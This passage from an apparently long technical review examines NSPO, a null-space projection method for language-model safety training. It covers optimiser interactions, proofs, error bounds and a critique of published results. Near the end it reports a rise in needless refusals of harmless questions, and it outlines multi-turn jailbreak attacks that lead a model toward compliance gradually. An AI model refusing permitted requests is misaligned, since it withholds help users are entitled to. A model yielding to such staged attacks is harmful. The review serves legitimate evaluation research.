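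*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in methods that remove only part of the gradient along protected directions. Halving the gradient along these directions also halves the square root of Adam's running average of squared gradients. Adam divides by this smaller number, which largely restores the step to its original size. Hu, Yu and colleagues predicted that the effective learning rate along these directions would double, and they measured an increase by a factor of 2.14.

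One repair puts the projected gradient into Adam's first-moment average and the original gradient into its second-moment average. In a test on a 256-million-parameter language model that learned eight domains in sequence, forgetting (the average loss of performance on earlier domains) was 12.6 without projection, 11.0 when both averages used the projected gradient, and 9.1 with the repair. When successive domains overlapped heavily, forgetting was 14.1 with the repair at a fixed strength, worse than the 13.2 without projection, and the repair worked only with a variable strength. Some of its benefit must have another cause, because a gain of 0.9 remained under gradient descent with momentum, which has no second-moment average.

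The repair does not work for NSPO, which removes the protected component completely. In the two-dimensional example, an original gradient of (3, 1) is projected to (0.2, −0.4). Dividing each projected entry by the size of the matching original entry gives (0.07, −0.4). This still changes the protected output, by −0.27 times the learning rate, because Adam scales the entries unevenly whichever gradient it uses to compute the scaling.

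### Weight decay

To keep weights from growing large, AdamW applies weight decay at each step, multiplying W by 1 − ηλ before adding the optimizer update, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. This shrinks the protected output WK by the same factor, and no projection of the gradient prevents it.

The effect is tiny at NSPO's settings. Niu and colleagues list a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the decay shrinks the weights by one part in 100 million at each step. They report an average training time of about four hours, which is roughly 170 steps at their reported speed for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Over that run, a protected output of 10 would fall to about 9.99998. It would fall to about 9.05 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a decay of 0.1 and 10,000 steps.

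A developer can turn off weight decay or apply it to the difference between the current and original weights. The second option preserves WK because that difference already lies in the null space and stays there when it shrinks.

The choice of optimiser is the larger uncertainty. The published update rule projects the gradient, but the table of settings doesn't name an optimiser. If the trainer passed the projected gradient to AdamW, the actual update generally left the null space at every step, and the test scores come from training under a looser constraint than the one in the equations. Anyone reproducing the work should check the released code to see which optimiser it uses and whether the projection comes before or after it.

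### Projecting the optimiser's step

A simple way to keep the update in the chosen subspace is to project last. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) did this in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* with Adam-NSCL, the method behind AlphaEdit's projection. Adam computes a candidate step from the ordinary gradient, and Adam-NSCL projects that step before applying it. The final step therefore lies in the subspace, however unevenly Adam scaled the coordinates. The method matched or beat existing ones on the image-classification benchmarks CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

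(Hu and colleagues include Adam-NSCL among the methods that feed a projected gradient to Adam, which is not how the original algorithm works. Its poor score in their high-overlap test is therefore weak evidence against projecting the step.)

Projecting only at the end can make the step point the wrong way. In the running example, the gradient is (3, 1) and Adam's first step is (1, 1). Projecting Adam's step gives (−0.2, 0.4), the exact opposite of the projected gradient (0.2, −0.4), so the step makes the training objective slightly worse. Wang and colleagues prove that the projected step never points against Adam's candidate step. This guarantees progress if the candidate is the gradient itself, but Adam's candidate can differ from the gradient.

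Projecting both before and after Adam avoids this. The gradient (3, 1) becomes (0.2, −0.4), Adam turns it into (1, −1), and the second projection gives (0.6, −1.2). In general, if the gradient is a row vector g and Adam's positive scaling factors form a diagonal matrix D, the step is gPDP. Its inner product with g is (gP)D(gP)ᵀ, which cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares with positive weights. Momentum can still carry a later step in the wrong direction, as it can in ordinary Adam.

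To keep certain weight matrices inside a subspace throughout training, *Subspace Networks* (2025) instead modifies AdamW so that all the weights in a row share one scaling factor. Multiplying a whole row by one number cannot move it out of the null space, so the same change would work for NSPO, though NSPO would lose Adam's separate scaling for each weight. Weight decay would still be a problem, because in NSPO only the change in the weights lies in the null space, whereas decay is harmless in *Subspace Networks* because the weights themselves lie in the subspace.

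The table compares these options for the first step, with K = (2, 1), gradient (3, 1) and no weight decay. All values are multiples of the learning rate. The last column gives the linear estimate of the change in the training objective, and higher is better. The row-scaled version uses the root mean square of the projected gradient across the row.

| Procedure | Step | Change in protected output | Change in objective |
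|---|---|---|---|
| Adam without projection | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| Project, then plain gradient step | (0.2, −0.4) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Project, then Adam | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| Adam, then project | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.2 |
| Project, Adam, project again | (0.6, −1.2) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Project, then Adam with one scale per row | (0.63, −1.26) | 0 | 0.63 |

For a training run that already uses AdamW, projecting twice is probably the easiest choice. It adds one matrix multiplication per layer and doesn't change the optimiser's internals. If some updates have already left the null space, projecting the total difference between the current and original weights, then adding the result to the original weights, can repair the run.

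### Time and memory

Niu and colleagues measured the time per training step and the peak GPU memory of three methods:

| Method | Llama3-8B-Instruct: seconds | Llama3-8B-Instruct: GB | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: seconds | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without KL penalty | 81.2 | 68.7 | 94.3 | 69.0 |
| GRPO | 108.5 | 70.5 | 128.9 | 68.7 |
| NSPO | 84.8 | 72.1 | 102.3 | 72.1 |

NSPO is more than 20% faster per step than standard GRPO on both models because it drops the KL penalty, which requires the reference model to process every response. Compared with GRPO without the penalty, NSPO takes 4.5% longer on Llama and 8.4% longer on Qwen, which adds roughly 10 to 20 minutes to a four-hour run. Part of the difference may come from response length, since a policy that writes shorter answers finishes its steps sooner.

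Niu and colleagues explain the low overhead by comparing the computation needed for the projection, of order d³ for layer width d, with that needed to process a sequence of length n, of order n²d + nd². They call the projection negligible because n is usually much larger than d, but in their own settings n is at most 512 tokens, while most layers in the Llama model have a width of 4,096. With these values d³ is about 69 billion and n²d + nd² is about 9.7 billion, so one projection takes around seven times as much computation as processing one response.

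The overhead is low because the trainer can add up the gradients from all the responses in a batch and project the sum once. With 256 responses, for instance, the projection takes about 3% as much compute as processing them, according to the formula. Its share of the total time is even smaller because generating the responses also takes time. The overhead is therefore small for large batches even when the responses are short, but it becomes noticeable if the trainer updates the model after only a few short responses.

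NSPO uses about 3 GB of extra GPU memory on either model. To keep this low, it holds one layer's projection matrix on the GPU at a time and stores the others in main memory. This is necessary if NSPO constrains every linear layer. In each block of the Llama model, one layer takes inputs of length 14,336, and its projection matrix occupies 0.8 GB at four bytes per entry. All the matrices together would need about 33 GB, but training already uses 69 GB of an 80 GB GPU.

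## What the projection guarantees, and under which conditions

Niu and colleagues prove that the projected gradient GP is never longer than the original gradient G, and that a small enough step along it doesn't make the safety objective worse. They also argue that the projection preserves general capability, but their algebra for this covers one layer at a time. All of this assumes a plain gradient step, without Adam or weight decay.

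### The projected gradient is never longer than the original

Proposition 4.1 states that

‖GP‖ ≤ ‖G‖

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Applying two matrices in turn can't stretch a vector by more than the product of their separate factors, so ‖GP‖ ≤ ‖G‖·‖P‖. Since PP = P, every eigenvalue λ of P satisfies λ² = λ, which makes it 0 or 1. For a symmetric matrix the spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue in absolute size, so ‖P‖ is 1, or 0 if P is the zero matrix.

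The bound is only relative to the length of G, though Niu and colleagues call it a stability guarantee and contrast it with methods such as clipping. If a bad batch makes G a thousand times too long, GP can be a thousand times too long as well, so a trainer still needs to limit the gradient's length. Scaling down the whole gradient does this and keeps it in the null space. Clipping each entry separately can move the gradient out of the null space, as Adam does.

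### A small projected step does not worsen the safety objective

The minus sign in the published update is harmless for the protected outputs, but it matters for safety. Niu and colleagues define J as GRPO's objective, which training should increase, then subtract its gradient and call J a loss function in the proof. Taken literally, their Theorem 4.2 would guarantee a step that makes the model no safer. The theorem makes sense if J in that passage means the negative of GRPO's objective. If J remains the quantity to maximise, the theorem states that for some learning rate η above zero,

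J(W + ηGP) ≥ J(W)

For a small step, J changes by about the inner product of G and the step, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. G consists of GP and a perpendicular remainder, so only GP contributes:

change in J ≈ η⟨G, GP⟩ = η‖GP‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, which cannot be negative. If the sum is positive, J rises for a small enough η, because the error in the linear approximation shrinks faster than the step.

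This argument fails if GP is zero, because there is no gain to outweigh the error. The theorem still holds because the step is also zero, so J doesn't change. The published proof doesn't treat this case separately, but its formula for the inner product is enough to settle it.

The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee progress. In the two-dimensional example with protected input (2, 1), a gradient of (4, 2) projects to (0, 0). Training could continue without ever changing that layer, and the theorem would still hold. Wang and colleagues state that their condition for learning a new task requires a strictly positive inner product, while their projection guarantees only a non-negative one. They report that the inner product was positive in their experiments.

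Even when the policy improves, progress can be slow, because a projection that keeps a fraction r of the gradient's length keeps only r² of the linear gain. For example, projecting the gradient (3, 1) to (0.2, −0.4) keeps 14% of its length but only 2% of the gain. When training updates many layers at once, their gains add up, so the model can improve as long as at least one layer has a non-zero projected gradient.

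The theorem also doesn't specify how small η must be. It applies to the exact gradient, but training uses an estimate from a limited number of responses, so an unlucky batch can produce a step that lowers the true objective, as it can in ordinary GRPO.

### From one layer to the whole network

The identity (W + ηGP)K = WK shows that a layer gives the same outputs for its recorded inputs after an update. This helps the whole model only if the layer still receives those inputs after training has changed the earlier layers. Wang and colleagues proved that it does for a network that learns a sequence of tasks, and their argument also applies to NSPO.

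Let Kᵢ be the inputs to layer i in the original model, and let Δᵢ be the total change to that layer's weights. Suppose ΔᵢKᵢ = 0 for every layer i.

1. The first layer receives the same inputs as before because the text is the same. Since Δ₁K₁ = 0, its outputs are the same too.
2. The operations between the layers, such as attention and activation functions, are fixed computations. They receive the same values as before, so the second layer's inputs are still K₂.
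3. Since Δ₂K₂ = 0, the second layer's outputs are also the same. Repeating the argument for each later layer reaches the model's final output.

For example, suppose the first layer has the rows (3, 4) and (1, −1), and the second layer has the single row (1, 5). The first layer turns the protected input (2, 1) into (10, 1), and the second turns that into 15. Training may add (1, −2) to the first layer's first row and (−2, 4) to its second, since both are perpendicular to (2, 1). It may also add (1, −10), which is perpendicular to (10, 1), to the second layer's row. That row becomes (2, −5), and the output is still 2×10 − 5×1 = 15, although every weight has changed.

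Attention makes each token's output depend on the tokens before it, so the sample has to include every token of a protected text. If the sample contains only questions, K doesn't contain the answers, so the proof guarantees only that the probabilities for each answer's first token stay unchanged.

### What the argument requires

The proof for the whole network requires that every layer has an exact null space, that a condition covers every parameter that training changes, and that the actual update satisfies those conditions.

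The simplest solution for parameters outside the weight matrices is to freeze them, but a developer can also extend the condition to some of them. A bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Adding this input changes the protected token from (2, 1) to (2, 1, 1), so an update (a, b, c) to the two weights and the bias must satisfy 2a + b + c = 0. For example, the bias can fall by 1 if the first weight rises by 0.5 and the second stays the same.

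The embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, is also easy to handle. Training can change the vectors of tokens that never occur in the sample, but must leave the others fixed. A normalisation weight is harder, because it multiplies one coordinate of every token's vector. Changing it alters the protected data unless that coordinate is zero for every protected token. Wang and colleagues penalised changes to these parameters in their image classifier instead of projecting them, so their proof doesn't strictly cover their own experiments.

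*Learning in the Null Space* (Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth, 2026) builds the subspace restriction into the weights. Its method, NESS, writes each layer's update as the product of a fixed matrix, which holds the free directions, and a smaller trainable matrix. The update then stays in the subspace with any optimiser, even with weight decay on the smaller matrix. NSPO could do the same by setting Δ = VÛᵀ and training only V.

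Rounding can still break the condition when a developer stores the finished weights. NSPO's settings include bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Storing a weight of that size can therefore change it by up to 0.00006, and these rounding errors aren't confined to the null space.

### When the null space is only approximate

NSPO treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue is below a threshold t, so ΔK is usually small instead of zero. We can work out how small for one layer. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the free eigenvectors of KKᵀ, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and let Δ be an update inside the free subspace. The squared change in the layer's outputs, added up over all the sampled tokens, is

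‖ΔK‖² = λ₁‖Δu₁‖² + λ₂‖Δu₂‖² + … ≤ t(‖Δu₁‖² + ‖Δu₂‖² + …) = t‖Δ‖²

The first equality holds because each eigenvalue is the sample's total squared activation along its eigenvector, and the cross terms between different eigenvectors are zero. The inequality replaces each eigenvalue with t, which is at least as large. The last equality holds because Δ has no component outside the free directions.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, the update (0, 0, 2) changed the output for the token (0, 0, 0.02) by 0.04. The squared change is 0.0016, which is below the bound of 5×10⁻⁴ × 4 = 0.002.

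For a rough estimate on a real layer, suppose it has 4,096 by 4,096 weights and the trainer projects each step after Adam has computed it. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Adam moves a weight by about 10⁻⁶ per step, or at most about 1.7×10⁻⁴ over 170 steps. This makes ‖Δ‖ at most about 0.7 and the bound about 2.4×10⁻⁴, so no sampled token's output vector can move by more than about 0.016. That is tiny if the vector's 4,096 entries are around 1 in size. Rounding the weights to bfloat16 could plausibly move the vector more, by about 0.1.

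The estimate is much weaker if the code divides KKᵀ by the number of tokens, because the threshold then limits only the average squared change per token. With 200,000 tokens, the root-mean-square change is still at most 0.016, but a single token's output could move by as much as 7 if all the change fell on it.

Pham and colleagues derive a similar bound for each sampled input, using the singular values of K, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of KKᵀ. Their threshold is a fraction of the overall size of K, so it scales with the layer's inputs. They tried fractions from 0.0001 to 0.01 on image classification and got better results with 0.0005 and 0.001. A high threshold made training almost unconstrained and caused heavy forgetting, while one that was too low could prevent the network from learning new tasks.

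Both bounds depend on the size of the update as well as the threshold. Pham and colleagues suggest using weight decay to keep the update small enough. Weight decay discourages large values but sets no maximum, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to measure the update or cap it. NSPO doesn't cap the update either. Proposition 4.1 compares one projected gradient with one original gradient, and many small steps can add up to a large update. Niu and colleagues report that NSPO shifts the model's parameters more than GRPO does, with or without the KL penalty. I think their evidence is weak because it consists of t-SNE plots, which distort distances when they reduce many dimensions to two.

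Experiments on image classifiers support the link between the threshold and forgetting. Wang and colleagues set their threshold as a multiple of the smallest eigenvalue and trained a network on 25 tasks in sequence from TinyImageNet. As the multiple rose from 10 to 50, the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks rose at every step, from 6.05 to 11.57 percentage points. The trend is much clearer than in NSPO's ablation, perhaps because small errors could add up over 24 further tasks. The test images were new to the network, so some of the loss probably comes from inputs that the sample didn't cover.

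Kong, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove the same trade-off in *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning*. They show that, under smoothness assumptions, a null space with more dimensions helps a network learn the new task but protects the old tasks less.

### How errors build up through the layers

The threshold bound assumes that a layer still receives its original inputs. If an earlier layer leaks slightly, this is no longer true.

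In the two-layer example, suppose the first layer produces (10.1, 1) instead of (10, 1). The updated second layer, with the row (2, −5), then gives 15.2 instead of 15. Its original row (1, 5) would have given 15.1. Half of the error comes from the original weights passing on the first layer's error, and the other half comes from the second layer's update, which is perpendicular to (10, 1) but not to (10.1, 1).

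Each layer adds its own leak and multiplies the error it receives by some factor. If every layer leaks 0.01 and multiplies the incoming error by 0.9, the total after 32 layers is about 0.1. With a factor of 1.1, the total is about 2. These are worst cases, since errors from different layers can partly cancel. But a language model's blocks usually add their output to their input, so an earlier error carries forward unless a later block removes it. The single-layer bound alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the final output is nearly unchanged.

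Kong and colleagues also note that when a network learns many tasks, the leaks alter its internal features, which makes the next estimate of the null space less accurate for the old tasks. NSPO computes its projection once, so this doesn't happen within a run. It could happen if a developer ran several rounds of safety training and recomputed K from the latest model each time.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

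Discussions of null-space methods often run four claims together, and the mathematics supports only two of them.

| Claim | Proved? | Conditions or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the sampled tokens don't change | Yes | Exact null space, all trained parameters covered, update inside the subspace |
| Capability on new inputs doesn't fall | No | Depends on how far new inputs extend into the free directions |
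| A small step doesn't worsen the safety objective | Yes | Exact gradient, plain gradient step, small enough learning rate |
| The deployed model is safe | No | Needs tests on new prompts and attacks, and a check of the classifier's errors |

Niu and colleagues generalise from the sampled tokens when they conclude that updates along the projected gradient don't degrade the model's general capabilities. For a new input x, the layer's output changes by Δx = ΔPx, so the protection also covers combinations of sampled inputs. But an input that lies mostly in the free directions has almost no protection. AlphaEdit's losses on related facts illustrate this.

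NSPO's results also suggest that the exact guarantee doesn't extend to general prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Niu and colleagues found that the model's representations of these prompts shifted about as much under NSPO as under standard GRPO, though less than under GRPO without the KL penalty. This evidence again comes from t-SNE plots, but an exact guarantee would have left the representations unchanged. A shift doesn't necessarily lower test scores, so experiments have to test whether the model keeps its capabilities. The original optimisation problem sets a tolerance for lost performance, and neither theorem shows that NSPO stays within it.

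The safety theorem is similarly narrow, covering only the average classifier reward on the training prompts, which can rise while the answers to some prompts get worse. It also guarantees no minimum total improvement. Training can stall because every projected gradient is zero, even if the model still answers many harmful requests.

None of these results limits unsafe behaviour during training either. NSPO samples responses to harmful prompts from a partly trained model and learns from the difference between the harmful and harmless ones. Unlike a CMDP, it sets no limit on harmful responses during this process. This may be acceptable if only a classifier reads the responses, but a developer who lets the model run code or talk to users during training needs separate safeguards.

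## How NSPO performed in tests, and how to read the results

Niu and colleagues tested NSPO on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training, both models answered far fewer harmful requests. Qwen kept its general capabilities, while Llama got slightly worse, mainly at following instructions. The tests did not measure an important side effect, refusals of harmless questions. Another group later measured these and found a sharp rise.

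### The experiment

NSPO trained on about 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, or 40% of the training set. The competing methods trained on all of it:

- DPO-S, DPO-H and DPO-Mix use direct preference optimisation (DPO) and favour the safer response, the more helpful response, or an even mix of the two.
- SafeRLHF uses reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness subject to a safety constraint.
- MoCAN and PeCAN first calculate how much weight safety needs relative to helpfulness, then train the model with that weight.
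- W-DOOR imitates safe responses and lowers the probability of harmful ones, token by token.
- BFPO trains on preference pairs, with targets that combine helpfulness rankings and safety labels.

Five of the seven safety tests (AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench and a set of PKU-SafeRLHF prompts) consist of harmful requests. The other two, HarmfulQA and ALERT, contain "red-team" prompts, which are meant to draw out unsafe answers. GPT-4 judges the responses, except on SORRY-Bench, which has its own classifier. Llama Guard supplies the reward during training but judges none of the tests, so a model that had only learned to fool Llama Guard would probably not do well on them.

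The capability tests are MMLU and SuperGPQA for knowledge; AlpacaEval for instruction following; GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench for mathematics and reasoning; and LiveCodeBench for programming.

### Results on the two models

This table gives plain averages of the published scores. The attack success rate (ASR) is better when lower, and capability is better when higher.

| Method | Llama: mean ASR (%) | Llama: mean capability | Qwen: mean ASR (%) | Qwen: mean capability |
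|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 | 58.9 |
| DPO-H | 44.7 | 38.2 | 10.7 | 58.3 |
| DPO-S | 4.3 | 38.9 | 11.3 | 58.5 |
| DPO-Mix | 8.8 | 39.4 | 11.9 | 58.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 20.2 | 29.2 | 17.7 | 44.3 |
| PeCAN | 4.6 | 37.9 | 12.5 | 58.7 |
| MoCAN | 8.1 | 43.3 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| W-DOOR | 6.3 | 40.8 | 3.8 | 42.5 |
| BFPO | 6.7 | 44.2 | 8.0 | 59.1 |
| NSPO | 3.1 | 43.0 | 3.2 | 59.1 |

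SORRY-Bench dominates the safety averages because its rates are so much higher than the rest, so the individual tests matter more. (Sun and colleagues give a similar warning about the average in their own results. They trained similar models on data from the same source, but NSPO isn't among the methods they list for comparison.)

On Qwen, NSPO cut the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench from 13.83% to 0.50%. On SORRY-Bench, the ASR fell from 41.88% to 19.54%, or from about 184 to 86 harmful responses out of 440. The MATH score rose from 74.80% to 75.05%, and four of the other capability scores moved by less than 0.05 points.

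On Llama, the ASR fell from 7.50% to 0.18% on HarmBench and from 34.15% to 16.81% on SORRY-Bench. GSM8K rose by about a point, but AlpacaEval fell from 96.15% to 93.23%. This drop is more serious than it looks, because the score measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from Alpaca-7B, a much weaker early model. Counting ties as half, the original Llama lost 3.85% of these comparisons and the NSPO version lost 6.77%, about three-quarters more.

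Several competitors beat NSPO on individual tests. On Llama, PeCAN and DPO-S reached SORRY-Bench ASRs of 12.79% and 14.83%, but their GSM8K scores fell from 75.44% to 59.36% and 62.55%. On Qwen, W-DOOR reached a SORRY-Bench ASR of 15.00%, but its MATH score fell from 74.80% to 37.15%. BFPO beat NSPO on six of the seven capability tests on Llama and four on Qwen, but its SORRY-Bench ASR remained at 29.73% on Llama and 34.31% on Qwen.

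NSPO didn't have the best result on every test, but no other method in the table combined such low ASRs with nearly unchanged capability on both models. The table is weaker evidence that the projection produced these results, because the methods differ in many other ways. For example, NSPO learns from responses the model generates during training, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs.

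Some of the competitors may also have run with unsuitable settings. DPO-S more than halved the ASR on SORRY-Bench for Llama but lowered it by only one point for Qwen. SafeRLHF, which should make a model safer, raised Qwen's ASR on HarmBench to 32.25%. Niu and colleagues took the settings for most of these methods from the official code, and settings that suit one starting model may not suit another. (DPO-H's poor safety on Llama is less surprising, since it trains only for helpfulness.)

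### The comparison with GRPO

Comparing NSPO with GRPO is a better test of the projection, since both use the same reward and basic algorithm. Niu and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the KL penalty and plotted the scores on five safety tests and five capability tests, but they don't give the numbers.

Without a KL penalty, GRPO made the model much safer but considerably less capable. With the penalty, the model kept more of its capability but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO, which ran without the penalty, kept most of the safety gain and most of the capability. This is the paper's best evidence that the projection helps, because NSPO and GRPO without the penalty should differ mainly in the projection.

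The runs may also differ in length. The table of settings lists one full pass through the data for GRPO and 0.4 of a pass for NSPO. If these settings apply to the ablation, GRPO trained on two and a half times as many examples and so had more opportunity to lose capability. The effect of the extra training may be small if the model already answers most training prompts safely after 0.4 of a pass, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of equally good responses. Stopping every run after the same number of steps would show whether the extra training matters.

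The comparison with the penalty is weak in a different way because it covers only one value of β, the penalty's weight. A larger β protects capability more but allows less safety training, so GRPO can produce a range of trade-offs. To show that the projection is better than the penalty, Niu and colleagues would need to train GRPO at several values of β and find that NSPO is safer than every version with the same capability.

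It isn't clear which of the two published penalty values the tests used. The higher one, 0.1, is two and a half times the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and the lower one, 0.001, is a fortieth of it. The large loss of safety would be easier to explain if the tests used 0.1, and a smaller penalty might then have come closer to NSPO's results.

### Does NSPO need less data?

Niu and colleagues also trained Qwen with NSPO on the full dataset and found almost no difference:

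| Share of training data | SORRY-Bench ASR (%) | Mean ASR, six safety tests (%) | Mean score, seven capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.82 | 4.4 | 59.31 |
| 100% | 20.68 | 4.2 | 59.30 |

The difference on SORRY-Bench is five responses out of 440. Niu and colleagues also report that the reward stays near zero after the first 40% of the data, which they take as a sign that further training would achieve little. Their interpretation makes sense if harmless responses earn zero and harmful ones earn a negative reward.

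Given this result, someone planning an NSPO run can probably stop early. But the result doesn't show that NSPO needs less data than other methods, because the others were trained only on the full set. W-DOOR or GRPO might also have levelled off after 40% of the data.

Niu and colleagues describe the saving as a saving in human-annotated data, but NSPO doesn't seem to need the annotations, because it gets human judgement indirectly, through the Llama Guard classifier. A developer could therefore try NSPO on unlabelled harmful prompts, provided the classifier is reliable on them.

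### How precise are the scores?

Some of the safety differences amount to only a few responses. Three runs on JailbreakBench produce 300 responses in total. For Qwen, the published rates correspond to nine harmful responses before training and two after. For Llama, they correspond to six before and four after, a change too small to mean much.

Niu and colleagues describe the error figures beside their scores as standard deviations across three independent runs. On GSM8K, however, the error figures for Qwen match the sampling error of a single run. The test has 1,319 questions, so a score of 81.96% has a standard error of 1.06 points, exactly the figure given for NSPO. The figures for the original model and BFPO match in the same way. If these figures are sampling errors, they measure the uncertainty from using a limited number of questions, not the variation between training runs.

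The error of 0.01 points for NSPO on SORRY-Bench with Qwen can't be right if the model answered each prompt once per run. One response out of 440 is worth 0.23 points, so if one run had differed by one response, the standard deviation would be at least 0.1. The 4.32-point spread between the main result and the ablations at nearly the same settings is a more realistic guide to the error. W-DOOR's 4.54-point lead over NSPO on this test is only slightly larger than that spread.

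The text and the tables also disagree in several places:

| Quantity | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in ASR on SORRY-Bench | 16.69 points | 17.34 (Llama), 22.34 (Qwen) |
| Largest fall in ASR on PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.28 points | 1.06 (Llama), 2.43 (Qwen) |
| Largest fall in ASR on ALERT | 1.02 points | 2.81 (Llama), 7.81 (Qwen) |
| Largest loss on a capability test | 2.67 points | 2.92 (AlpacaEval, Llama) |
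| Qwen's ASR on ALERT before training | not given | 8.62% (main results), 3.52% (ablations) |

The first three errors understate NSPO's gains, so they look like leftovers from an earlier draft. The last error matters more. Niu and colleagues drew about 2,500 ALERT prompts at random, but a new draw would normally change the rate by less than one percentage point, and the two starting rates differ by about five. The main results and the ablations probably used different prompts, judges or settings. NSPO's final rate of 0.81% is a 91% reduction from a starting rate of 8.62%, or a 77% reduction from 3.52%. Either is a large improvement, but readers shouldn't compare ALERT scores from the main results with those from the ablations.

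### What the models could already do

The developers of both models had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. Before NSPO, Llama answered only 1.36% of AdvBench prompts harmfully, and Qwen 1.28%. NSPO therefore had to extend the models' existing tendency to refuse, which may need much smaller changes than teaching refusal from scratch. The small loss of capability might not hold for a model with no safety training, for which the projection could remove more of what the model has to learn.

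The capability tests also overlap with the data that NSPO protects, since the general instructions and mathematics problems in the protected sample come from the sources behind AlpacaEval and GSM8K. MMLU and SuperGPQA are better tests of whether the protection extends to other material. Qwen's scores on them barely changed, while Llama's fell by 0.15 points on MMLU and 0.71 on SuperGPQA. The one clear loss was on AlpacaEval, even though the protected sample should have helped most there.

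Sample answers in the appendix raise a further question about how the tests presented the prompts. These answers respond to a request for sites with pirated copies of a Spider-Man film, although the appendix mistakenly prints a different prompt above them. The original Llama lists several sites, while the NSPO version declines and suggests legal ways to watch the film. But four of the five answers, including these two, begin with a sentence that only the user would write, such as "I'm not looking to pay for it."

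Chat models tend to continue the user's message like this when the prompt lacks the special tokens that mark where the message ends. Models also refuse less reliably without those tokens, because their safety training normally includes them. If the safety tests left them out too, the original models may have looked less safe than they are in normal use, which would exaggerate NSPO's gains.

### Refusing harmless questions

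A model can get a perfect ASR by refusing everything. Most of the capability tests wouldn't reveal a model that refuses too often but not always, because their questions, such as algebra problems, don't sound dangerous. Such a model is more likely to refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process.

In their introduction, Niu and colleagues recognise the danger of a perfectly safe model that refuses harmless questions. Their appendix includes instructions for a judge to sort answers to OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. But the January 2026 preprint contains no OR-Bench results. In the abstract of the ICLR version, they claim that NSPO doesn't sacrifice accuracy in mathematics, coding or instruction following, but they don't mention over-refusal.

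Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, supply the missing measurement. They compared NSPO with their own method, which trains a model to behave as it would with a set of written safety rules in its prompt. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, on which a higher score means fewer needless refusals:

| Model | Mean ASR before → after NSPO (%) | XSTest before → after NSPO (%) | Mean capability before → after NSPO |
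|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.32 → 6.35 | 92.0 → 83.6 | 24.74 → 24.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.52 → 8.15 | 94.4 → 84.8 | 43.79 → 43.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 23.93 → 3.93 | 96.4 → 87.6 | 51.79 → 51.00 |

The first and last columns support the main claims for NSPO, on two models that Niu and colleagues didn't try. The middle column shows a drawback that didn't appear in their tests. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the XSTest score went from 5.6 to 15.2 points below perfect, so needless refusals nearly tripled. This is unsurprising, because nothing in NSPO's training rewards answering harmless questions.

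Other training methods also cause over-refusal. Supervised fine-tuning on safe responses lowered the same model's XSTest score to 81.6%, and GRPO with a reward model that is given the written rules lowered it to 82.0%. PolicyAlign scored higher, at 88.8%, and had a lower mean ASR than NSPO. A trade-off as steep as NSPO's is therefore avoidable, at least on these tests.

In the same experiment, NSPO preserved capabilities no better than Wu and colleagues' version of GRPO, which has no null-space projection. GRPO's capability averages on the three models were 24.77, 43.62 and 51.00, and NSPO's were 24.30, 43.58 and 51.00. The tests can detect an alignment tax, since supervised fine-tuning cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 43.79 to 38.04, but GRPO largely avoided the tax without a projection. The two methods had different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the projection's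 effect, but it does suggest that the size of the tax depends on the training recipe.

Wu and colleagues are also promoting their own method, and researchers usually tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own. An independent replication would need to run NSPO with its original data and settings and add an over-refusal test. Tests on other kinds of model would also help. The models in both papers date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. To protect a model's ability to reason this way, a developer would probably have to include its reasoning steps in the sample used to compute the projection.

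### Harder attacks

A model with a low ASR on direct requests may still be vulnerable to a determined attacker. HarmBench is a framework for testing models against automated attacks, but Niu and colleagues used its plain harmful requests. Wu and colleagues included two tests with adversarial prompts, WildJailbreak and Fortress. The original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on 62.26% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 61.0% of the Fortress prompts, despite an ASR of 0.58% on AdvBench. NSPO reduced these failure rates to 13.67% and 18.4%. That is a large improvement on prompts unlike most of its training data, but the model still gave harmful answers to about one in six adversarial prompts.

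An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that an aligned model may refuse a harmful request made in a single message but comply when the conversation leads up to it gradually. They also prove that low training loss on single prompts does not by itself guarantee low risk over a conversation.

Part of the reason is probability. If a model that has been safe so far has at least probability p of answering unsafely at each turn, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. With p at 1% and 20 turns, this lower bound is about 18%. p may also rise during the conversation, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next one. TRACE, which Li and colleagues designed to resist such attacks, still had a mean ASR of 28.98% across seven multi-turn attacks on five models.

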